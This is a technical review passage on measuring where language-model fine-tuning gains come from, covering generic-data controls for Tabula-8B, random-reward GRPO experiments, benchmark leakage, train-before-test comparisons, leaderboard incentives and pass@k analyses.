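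The format examples need the most care, because a labelled example in the benchmark's format usually also teaches something about the task. One solution is to use questions from another subject that the starting model already answers correctly when it has to choose from the permitted answers. Those examples show where the answer goes and how to write it, but add few new facts. Another run can present the same questions and answers as ordinary prose. If both runs improve the score equally, the format wasn't the cause.

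### Why the order matters

In a hypothetical case, the starting model scores 50. Fine-tuning on general data alone raises the score to 56, on target data alone to 57, and on both together to 60. The target data account for seven of the ten points gained if the calculation adds them first, but only four if it adds them after the general data.

| Order | First step | Second step | Target data's share of the gain |
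|---|---|---|---|
| Target data first | Target data, +7 | General data, +3 | 70% |
| General data first | General data, +6 | Target data, +4 | 40% |

Both rows are correct. A team that already has general data and is deciding whether to pay for target data should use the 4-point figure. A team that has only target data and could add a free instruction collection should expect 3 points from it. Anyone who reports a single percentage has to state the convention behind it. The Shapley value, which averages over the two orders, gives the target data 5.5 points and the general data 4.5. It treats both kinds of data alike, but it doesn't correspond to a choice the team faces. The number of scores it requires also doubles with each added ingredient, reaching eight for three ingredients and 16 for four.

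The order matters because the separate gains, 6 and 7, add up to 13 instead of 10. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = both − general only − target only + starting model = 60 − 56 − 57 + 50 = −3

A negative interaction suggests that the two datasets' effects overlap. For instance, both may have taught the model to finish its answers, which it needs to learn only once. The interaction can also be negative because the score is near its ceiling.

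Regularisation tends to produce a positive interaction. In the one-parameter example with scarce data, neither kind of data reduced the error by itself, but an even mixture halved it. The whole gain came from combining them, so it can't be meaningfully split into a percentage for each. The clearest sign of regularisation in these runs is therefore a large gain from the mixture over target data alone, with no gain in the generic-data control. Overlap and regularisation can cancel out, so an interaction of zero doesn't rule out either.

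Interactions are hard to estimate with precision because they combine the errors of four scores. If each score has an independent standard error of one point, the interaction has a standard error of two, and the −3 in this example could easily be due to chance. Repeated training runs and paired comparisons on the same questions reduce the uncertainty.

### Tabula-8B and a control without tables

Tabular prediction means working out one entry in a row of a table from the others, such as whether a day was sunny, rainy or snowy from its date, rainfall and maximum temperature. In *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024) fine-tuned the base model Llama 3-8B for this task to produce Tabula-8B. They turned each row into short sentences, listed the permitted answers, and computed the loss only on the answer. The training rows came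 from T4, a collection of about 4 million tables from the web and GitHub. With up to 32 solved rows in the prompt, Tabula-8B was 5 to 15 points more accurate than standard methods such as XGBoost trained on the same number of rows.

That comparison shows that Tabula-8B predicts well, but not that it learned to do so from tables. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) therefore adds a generic-data control, which is Tabula-8B's base model fine-tuned on 50,000 Alpaca examples that contain no tables. It compares this control with Tabula-8B on 165 Kaggle datasets, with four solved rows in every prompt. In 119 of the datasets, the answer is a category, such as whether a customer will leave.

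| Model | Accuracy | Mean lift over the commonest answer | Datasets with no positive lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no fine-tuning | 47.7% | −9.4 | 75.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on Alpaca | 58.6% | +1.6 | 60.5% |
| Tabula-8B | 63.5% | +6.5 | 50.4% |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised accuracy by 10.9 points, which is 69% of Tabula-8B's gain over the base model.

#### The commonest answer as a baseline

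The lift in the table is a model's accuracy minus the accuracy of always giving the dataset's most common answer. This baseline matters because many of the datasets are unbalanced. For example, Tabula-8B predicted strokes with 94.9% accuracy, but a program that always predicted no stroke would get the same score.

The base model's negative lift suggests that much of the Alpaca model's gain comes from answer format. On one weather dataset, the base model scored 0.1%, the Alpaca model 60.4% and Tabula-8B 77.4%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 43.8%. The base model's near-zero score suggests that the scorer couldn't read most of its answers. Restricting the base model to the permitted answers would show how much ability its unreadable answers hid, but the experiment didn't include that run.

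The baseline also makes the control look less impressive. Gorla and Puduppully stress that the Alpaca model reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy, but always giving the most common answer would reach 90%, with a score of about 57%. Above that baseline, the Alpaca model's 1.6 points are about a quarter of Tabula-8B's 6.5. The 69% figure measures how much of the improvement over a poorly performing base model general training can match.

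A model can fall below this baseline and still have learned something, because the baseline uses the answer frequencies in the test set, which a model can't infer reliably from four solved rows. On a dataset of Uber journeys, Tabula-8B was 8.7 points below the baseline, but its Cohen's kappa was 0.167. Kappa is zero when predictions match the true answers only as often as expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs, so Tabula-8B's predictions contained some information about the journeys.

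#### Numerical answers and the format run

In the other 46 datasets, the answer is a number, such as a share price, and the model has to say which quartile of the observed values it falls in. Tabula-8B's median lift on these was about 33 points, compared with 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and −0.3 on questions with several categories.

To test whether the format explained this, Gorla and Puduppully trained another model, Alpaca+Q, on the Alpaca data plus 10,000 examples in the quartile format. The examples came from 20 of the 46 datasets, which left 26 for testing.

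| Model | Mean lift, all 26 | 12 stock and financial datasets | 14 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.6 | – | – |
| Alpaca+Q | 25.8 | 48.2 | 6.7 |
| Tabula-8B | 34.0 | 66.1 | 6.5 |

Alpaca+Q closed 71% of the gap between the Alpaca model and Tabula-8B. On the other 14 datasets, it matched Tabula-8B on average, which Gorla and Puduppully take as a sign that format and leakage explain the whole difference.

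But the 10,000 examples were labelled rows from real tables, so they gave the model practice at tabular prediction as well as showing it the format. One of the 20 training datasets contains Roblox share prices and another contains gold prices, both good practice for the share-price tests. Four more contain insurance charges, and on a test set of medical insurance prices, Alpaca+Q scored 83.4% and Tabula-8B 65.9%. The insurance training and test data may even share records, which would mean the control has leakage too.

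The clearest evidence that the examples taught more than the quartile format comes from a dataset of Peloton workouts, where the task is to predict a workout's day of the week from its date. The Alpaca model scored 21.2%, the same as always guessing the most common day, while Alpaca+Q scored 94.2%. None of the added examples had a weekday as its answer. They seem to have taught the model to use the information in a row, or at least to draw on calendar knowledge it already had.

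Equal averages don't show equal skills either. Tabula-8B scored higher than Alpaca+Q on a set of horror films (53.7% to 40.2%) but lower on a set of US house prices (27.6% to 37.0%).

#### How much the leaks explain

Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 for test items from the datasets on which Tabula-8B did best, and found problems in eight of the top ten. T4 contained all 753 rows of a dataset on women's employment, including the answers, although some of the column names differed. It also contained share-price rows several times, with the closing price that the model had to predict. The share-price questions were easy even without a leak, because the prompt included an adjusted closing price that was often identical to the answer.

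The Peloton leak is more indirect. T4 has no Peloton records, but 844 rows from other tables, such as bus timetables and power-grid logs, pair one of the test dates with its weekday. A search for copied rows would miss this. Yet Alpaca+Q scored 94.2% without any training on T4, close to Tabula-8B's 99.4%. On a Pokémon dataset, where the model has to name each creature's type, Tabula-8B scored 99.0% and Alpaca+Q 96.8%, even though T4 contained the answers to all 98 questions that the Alpaca model got wrong. Leaks may account for the last few points of Tabula-8B's score in both cases, but not for most of it.

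The documented leaks also explain little of the average gap on the 119 classification datasets. Without the five datasets that Gorla and Puduppully counted as contaminated, Tabula-8B's lead over the Alpaca model falls only from 4.9 to 4.1 points. The other 114 may contain more leaks, because the search covered only the top performers.

#### What the missing run would add

No model in the experiment trained on both Alpaca and T4. The split of 69% for instruction tuning and 31% for tables therefore comes from comparing two separate fine-tunes, not from adding one dataset to the other. The missing score could change the interpretation a great deal:

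| Hypothetical score with both datasets | Tables add, after Alpaca | Alpaca adds, after tables |
|---|---|---|
| 63.5% | 4.9 points | 0 points |
| 70% | 11.4 points | 6.5 points |

In the first row, a model learns everything from the tables that it would learn from Alpaca, and a little more. In the second, it learns a good deal from each dataset that it wouldn't learn from the other. The published scores fit both rows equally well. They show that general training can match much of the gain, but not that Tabula-8B made its gain in the same way.

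The two fine-tunes also differed in much more than their data. Gardner and colleagues updated all the weights over 40,000 steps and about 8 billion tokens. Gorla and Puduppully used LoRA for one pass over 50,000 short examples, or about 390 steps. They argue that any weakness of LoRA would lower their control's score, which would only strengthen their case. That is reasonable for the 69%, but by the same reasoning some of the remaining 31% could come from longer training rather than from tables. A closer control would train on as many general tokens as Tabula-8B saw, using the same method and its own learning-rate search. Training on T4 rows with shuffled answers would then help show how much of the gain requires correct answers.

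### Random rewards and the choice of model family

The Alpaca control removes tables from the training data and keeps the rest of instruction tuning. In reinforcement learning, a control can remove the correct answers instead. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, did this with GRPO, which has the model write a group of answers to each question and gives each a reward r. The training signal for an answer is

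A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Normally, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. In the control, a coin toss decided the reward, so A averaged zero for both correct and wrong answers.

The coin toss still raised the accuracy of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500:

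| Reward for | Gain from a start of 49.4%, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The commonest of the starting model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| Chosen wrong answers | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Results from this model alone suggest that rewarding correct answers raises the score only 7.7 points more than random rewards do. Shao and colleagues therefore tried eight other models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most kinds of reward, including rewards for wrong answers. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse when rewarded for wrong answers or at random, and the OLMo models improved clearly only when the rewards reflected the right answer. Using the same control on OLMo, researchers would have attributed almost the whole gain to the correct answers.

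One reason for the difference is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to write Python code in its answers, though it had no way to run it. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues got much of the same gain without training by making every answer begin "Let's solve this using Python". This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%, because encouraging code helps only a model that has learned to use it well.

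A generic-data control can mislead in the same way, because some base models already answer in the right form and have less to gain from general instructions. Gorla and Puduppully tested only Llama-3-8B, so their 69% figure may not hold for other model families. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including runs with uninformative rewards.

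#### Memorised answers

Later work questioned both the size of the gain and its cause. Chandak and colleagues criticised the experiment's low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better without a chat template, and that much of its apparent gain only brought it up to the level it had already reached without one.

Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised much of the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of questions, neither model completed any. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic, which it can't have seen before. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step calculations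 and even less on ten-step ones. This supports memorisation as an explanation, but the new problems also differ in kind from those in MATH500, and long decimal calculations may give the model less opportunity to use its other habits.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the model by copying its internal signals, layer by layer, from the trained version into the original. They traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20 and found no similar pattern in Llama. But they treated every question that changed from wrong to right during training as leaked, so their leaked set may include questions the model solved by better reasoning or formatting. On LiveMathBench, the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute that smaller gain to format and to abilities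 the model already had.

#### Strong models, clipping and luck

The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* explains the gains by clipping, a limit on how much GRPO can change a token's probability in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.10 can rise only to 0.12. For a token that starts at 0.85, the cap would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random updates could therefore strengthen what the model already tends to write.

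Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without it. They also saw gains in a Llama model that had been trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers, so Llama models can benefit. They attribute this to strong models writing few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. They argue that memorisation can't be the cause, but add that the Llama model's base and its teacher both show signs of having seen MATH500, which weakens the argument.

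In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided leaked questions by using newly generated word problems. They also compared versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in training, and ran eight random-reward fine-tunes from each of the two versions below.

| Version of OLMo-2-7B | Starting accuracy | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
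|---|---|---|---|
| End of general pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| After 5 billion more tokens of selected data | 13.5% | – | 26.8 points |

OLMo had seemed unaffected by random rewards in the earlier experiments, so a model's family isn't enough to predict how it will respond. When Mao and colleagues trained both versions on the same answers with the same random rewards, the later version still gained more, so the quality of the answers that happen to be rewarded doesn't fully explain the difference either.

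The questions themselves mattered little. Another test replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The gain can't come from learning to solve the training problems, since there were none. It more likely comes from a change in how the model approaches or formats its answers.

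The gains also varied widely between runs. In the second row of the table, four of the eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5% and account for most of the average gain. Across the 12 versions saved in that later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than ten points. A team that ran this control once, even on the version with the largest average gain, would have had about an even chance of missing the effect.

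## Comparing models after equal practice on the task

Control runs require a known starting model and a free choice of training data. Someone comparing models from different developers has neither, and one model may have had more training on the benchmark's kind of task than another. To account for this, a train-before-test comparison gives every model the same further training on the task before testing it.

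The same method can check a single fine-tune. If a model scores higher on MMLU after training on general instruction data, researchers can train both the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the same large set of multiple-choice questions, then compare them again. The fine-tuned model's lead should disappear if it came only from multiple-choice practice in the general data, and remain if it came from something the extra practice can't supply.

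### How much practice is enough

Practice has to continue until it no longer raises either model's score. In a hypothetical case, practice can add at most 10 points to a model's score, and each unit of practice adds half of the points that remain. The general data already gave the fine-tuned model two units of practice, worth 7.5 points.

| Further practice for both models | Gap if only practice differs | Gap if the fine-tuned model is also 3 points better |
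|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 units | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 5 units | 0.2 | 3.2 |

After two units, a team could mistake the remaining 1.9-point gap for a real difference. After five, the gap is close to the true difference in both columns.

### Older and newer base models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, used this method to find out why newer base models score higher. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, and split them by whether they were trained before or after November 2023. Around then, developers began reporting that they included instruction data in pretraining or chose pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores.

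Newer models have often had more pretraining, so the comparison has to hold the amount of computation fixed. The team fitted this equation to the scores:

A = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + δ · New + ε

- A is a model's accuracy, and r is the accuracy of random guessing.
- C is the computation used in pretraining, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Llama-2-7B, with 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10²² operations.
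- c is the point on the logarithmic scale below which models only guess, and α is how quickly accuracy rises beyond it.
- New is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so δ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation.
- ε is the part of the score that the equation doesn't explain.

The newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model for three passes over the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models no longer had a statistically significant lead on either benchmark.

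The MMLU result is more precise than the GSM8K result. In a related regression, the newer models' remaining lead was −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 points on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −2 to +1 points on MMLU and −6 to +6 on GSM8K. Practice accounts for most of the lead on both, but up to a third of the 19 points on GSM8K could have another cause.

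The gap could also have closed because the practice damaged the newer models. At the standard learning rate, several newer models and no older ones got worse, so the team trained those models at a lower rate. On MMLU, they also gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and left the older models' settings unchanged. This moved the newer models only from 0.5 points behind the older ones to 0.5 points ahead, so damage is an unlikely explanation.

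### Recreating the gap

If practice explains the newer models' lead, giving older models practice should produce a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of the larger pre-2023-cutoff models for one pass over the practice data and compared them with the originals. The copies led the originals by slightly more than the newer models had led the older ones. After both groups received the full practice, the difference disappeared. Practice alone can therefore create a lead of this size, and equal practice can remove it, but the experiment does not show that the newer models gained their lead this way.

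A second experiment changed the form of the questions. Evaluators usually score ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the full text of each possible answer, without showing it the list of options. Newer models had no significant lead when scored this way. When the team rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options in the prompt, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Training every model on the multiple-choice practice data removed that lead too.

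Conversely, when the team scored MMLU by the probability of each answer's text, the newer models' lead disappeared. Those models seem to have been better at choosing a letter, but no more likely to know the answer. This is also evidence against leakage as the main cause, since a model that had memorised the answers should have done well in both formats.

### Where a gap remains

Equal practice didn't close the gap on every benchmark. The team tested the same models on five harder benchmarks, using practice data they had already collected. On GPQA and MuSR, the newer models' lead fell to 0.2 points or less. On BIG-Bench Hard, it fell by 40% to 1.5 points and was no longer significant. The lead fell by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and by a third on the hardest MATH problems, and it remained significant on both.

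Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the practice data suited these two benchmarks less well. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When they removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, the newer models' lead after practice fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. But most of the lead remained, and removing options also makes the questions easier, so the newer models may just be somewhat better at hard problems.

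A lead that remains after equal practice doesn't prove greater ability either. A model that has memorised leaked test answers could keep its advantage, because practice on similar questions doesn't give the other models those answers. The team still has to search for leaks.

Equal practice removes many differences between groups of models, but models with more pretraining still do better. Models trained on both English and Chinese led mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K before practice, and these gaps also disappeared afterwards. Among the older models, the logarithm of pretraining computation explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before practice and 95% after 64,000 practice examples.

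### Rankings across 24 benchmarks

If unequal practice distorts scores, it should also make different benchmarks rank models differently. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this on 24 benchmarks with 61 base and instruction-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA to fine-tune every model separately on each benchmark's training set, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. For each one, they tried three learning rates and kept the version that scored best on separate validation questions.

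They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of models that the rankings place in the same or the opposite order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. On average across the 276 pairs of benchmarks, τ rose from 0.52 without practice to 0.76 with it, and it rose in 274 of the pairs. Ignoring ties, this means the share of model pairs that two benchmarks order the same way rose from 76% to 88%. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, so the typical number of disagreements between two benchmarks fell from about 440 to 220.

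The largest changes occurred where the form of the answer matters most. On NQ-Open, where models answer in their own words, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74 after practice. The base model Gemma-2-9B ranked first on NQ-Open before practice and its instruction-tuned version ranked 17th. Afterwards, they ranked first and second. Qwen2.5-14B moved from second to third, while its instruction-tuned version rose from 24th to fourth. These positions are approximate because the published ranking reorders models whose scores are too close to separate. Instruction tuning apparently changed how these models answered much more than what they could learn to answer.

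After practice, a single underlying score per model explained 86% of the variation across benchmarks, up from 70%, and that score rose with pretraining computation. This agreement between rankings doesn't show that they are right, because the largest model in the study has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and rankings that mostly reflected size would also agree. A model with a real strength in one subject would make the rankings agree less.

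One result suggests that the fine-tuning didn't create the agreement. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each base model predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had come out. This ranking, taken before any fine-tuning, had an average τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

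The choice of benchmarks also favoured the method. Most of the 24 are multiple-choice tests, and the researchers left out five others on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning. The gain in agreement may be smaller for long written answers or for tasks that are hard to teach with a few thousand examples.

### Practice without a training set

The result of equal practice depends on the practice data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 worked solutions from each of four public collections. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by over 16% depending on the collection. Some benchmarks, such as the AIME competitions, have no official training set.

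They therefore replaced the training set with reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions, in two stages:

1. The model repeatedly answers a single question whose answer is known, and training rewards correct answers. This teaches it the expected format.
2. The model answers each test question 32 times without access to the correct answer. Training rewards the answers that agree with the most common one.

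If 14 of the 32 answers to a question are 72 and no other answer is as common, training makes 72 more likely, even if it is wrong. The method can therefore make a model more consistent, but it has an outside source of correct answers only for the first question.

Training on the test questions could cause overfitting, even without their answers. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves. Changing the single labelled question moved the result by less than 1%, compared with over 16% for changing the training dataset. This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it should, because swapping one example for another from the same benchmark is a much smaller change than swapping whole datasets.

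The single labelled question can be essential. In one experiment on a test of clinical diagnosis, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained without the first stage and answered "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases, because the reward depended only on agreement. Several models trained with both stages improved greatly on the same test. Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, below random guessing, to 42.3%, and MedGemma-3-4B, an instruction-tuned medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%. The training supplied no medical facts beyond the one labelled case, so these models must have had abilities that their ordinary test scores did not reflect.

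#### Reasoning models and their starting model

Wang and Heckel also applied the method to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points in the published scores. After equal practice, the gap almost vanished, and the base model overtook several of the fine-tuned versions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a much stronger model's solutions, kept its lead. That lead could be larger than measured, because the test limited answers to 3,072 tokens and may have cut off some of the model's long solutions.

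They conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task instead of better reasoning. Part of the 27 points is probably not real, because the published scores came from different set-ups, and Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured a much higher starting score for this model. The practice is also very similar to the training being examined. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding this same base model for agreeing with its own most common answers helped almost as much as rewarding correct ones.

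This practice therefore gives the base model nearly the same treatment that the other models had already received. The result shows that those fine-tuning recipes added little that a model can't get from unlabelled questions and one answer. This is good evidence that they taught little new mathematics, but it doesn't show that the improvement came only from format, because a model that has learned to settle on its most reliable line of reasoning solves more problems.

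### When practice hides a real difference

A train-before-test comparison measures how well a model can do after training on the task, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. Most people, however, use a model without training it further. If an instruction-tuned model answers customers' questions correctly and its base model rambles, the difference matters to them even if a day of training would remove it. In the blog post *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang therefore treats ordinary scores as the guide for choosing a model to use immediately, and scores after training on the task as the guide for choosing one to fine-tune.

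Practice can also add real ability. The 600,000 mathematics examples in the GSM8K comparison amount to about 200 million tokens, enough for a weak model to learn a good deal of arithmetic and problem-solving. Suppose one model learned to solve word problems in pretraining and another learned it only from the practice data. They score the same after practice, but the first model's original lead was a real difference in ability. If a lead disappears after practice, the practice data could replace whatever produced it. That could be a format-specific trick or a useful skill, depending on what the data cover.

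The cloze experiment helps settle this for MMLU, because the newer models' lead disappeared there without any training. GSM8K has no equivalent experiment, so the claim that its 19-point gap came mainly from training on the test task is true only if learning to do school mathematics counts as training on the test task.

If a team has mixed general data into its own fine-tune and the model's lead vanishes after equal practice, the general data may have provided task practice, taught the answer format, or acted as a regulariser. In the last case, a large practice set would make the regularisation unnecessary. The generic-data control can help tell regularisation from the other two explanations.

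The computing time depends on the size of the practice set. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on H100 processors to fine-tune their models and 400 hours to test them. For a 600-million-parameter model on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel needed 19 minutes for an ordinary test, about 10 hours with the supervised practice data and about two hours with their own method. Their method doesn't suit programming tasks, because two correct programs may look quite different, so a majority vote has little meaning. Neither method works on commercial models that outsiders can't train.

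### Incentives to practise for the test

If leaderboards reward developers for a higher rank, developers have a reason to practise for the test. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model this as a game in which each developer chooses how much extra training on the benchmark's task to pay for. The developer in rank r gains by overtaking the one above if

c(eᵣ) < Rᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ

where eᵣ is the smallest amount of extra training that would be enough, c is its cost and R is the reward for each rank. They prove that if this holds for any rank, the game has no stable outcome in which every developer is content with its choice. In a stable outcome, the lowest-ranked developer would save money by dropping practice that didn't raise its rank. The next one up would then have no need to defend its place, and so on to the top. But once nobody practises, overtaking pays again.

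When every model gets equal practice before the test, a lower-ranked model needs more extra training to overtake a higher-ranked one, because further training has diminishing returns. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. Without equal practice, 18 training steps were enough to change the ranking. After every model had trained for 3,000 steps, changing it would take at least 384,668 more. With enough equal practice, no developer gains by adding extra practice of its own, and the models rank in order of ability.

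The second figure comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the training the team ran. The proof also assumes that a more capable model scores higher than a weaker one whenever both have had equal practice, so the correct ranking follows partly from the assumptions. A developer who found better practice data, rather than using more of the same, might overtake a rival with much less training.

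Evidence that developers' optimisation distorts scores in practice is also mixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' general capabilities twice, once from nine benchmarks classed as optimisation targets and once from ten classed as non-targets, and found no statistically significant difference. With so few benchmarks, the test could have missed a moderate effect. It would also miss practice that raised scores on both groups, such as general training on multiple-choice questions.

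## Testing whether the ability is new

Training both models equally on the task shows whether one model's lead survives, but not whether a fine-tuned model solves problems that its starting model could not solve at all. Researchers have tried to find out by letting both models attempt each problem many times, changing the problems, varying the amount of training data, and measuring how much information the fine-tuning has to add. Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but the same tests apply to instruction fine-tuning.

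### Many attempts at the same problem

The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over a benchmark. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Since nobody knows p, researchers sample n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

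Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With ten answers, two of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Substituting c/n for p in the first formula would give 49%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 problems before fine-tuning. It solves 20 of them 90% of the time, 60 of them 20% of the time, and the other 20 never. Fine-tuning raises its success rate on the group of 60 from 20% to 45% and changes nothing else.

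| Attempts (k) | Starting model, pass@k | Fine-tuned model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 55.4% | 74.5% |
| 16 | 78.3% | 80.0% |
| 64 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The fine-tuned model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it solves the same 80 problems as the starting model. Researchers call this pattern sharpening because training has made the model more likely to produce correct solutions that the starting model could already write.

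Pass@64 can also stay the same when the model gains five problems and loses five others, so comparing the lists of solved problems as well as the totals is useful. A model can also fail 64 times on a problem that it is able to solve. If its chance of success is 1% per attempt, it will fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time. With 256 attempts, it will fail them all 8% of the time.

### Sharper sampling, fewer solvable problems

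*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. In one experiment, the team trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

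| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By the end of training, the model's single-attempt accuracy on unseen problems had nearly tripled, but it could solve about 43 fewer of them when allowed 256 attempts at each. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning helps models find solutions more efficiently but adds no new reasoning.

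The loss of solvable problems may be partly due to overfitting. Most of the loss came after step 150, when accuracy rose by another 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the unseen ones. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar decline when they ran supervised fine-tuning for too many passes over the training data.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, offers an explanation for why training with GRPO can make a model lose solutions it could previously find. A model trained with GRPO learns from a problem only if its sampled answers include both right and wrong ones. If the starting model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one, so the model learns nothing about that problem from them. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the model favour its usual approaches more, and it can stop producing the rare correct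 solution before training rewards it. Zhou therefore adds a regulariser only for problems that the starting model fails in all eight trial attempts. On these problems, training omits the reward and penalises movement away from the starting model's predictions. Across three training runs, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and the number of problems solved in many attempts, compared with ordinary GRPO.

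A smaller study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The starting model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. This was an easy test to pass, because the team had chosen each problem based on a single wrong answer, and the starting model's success rate on these problems was 23.5% per attempt.

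### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Models don't guess uniformly, but a high pass@1024 on such a test is weak evidence of ability.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were five of six for the base model, leaving out an unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. The results followed the same pattern in programming, where unit tests make guessing much harder.

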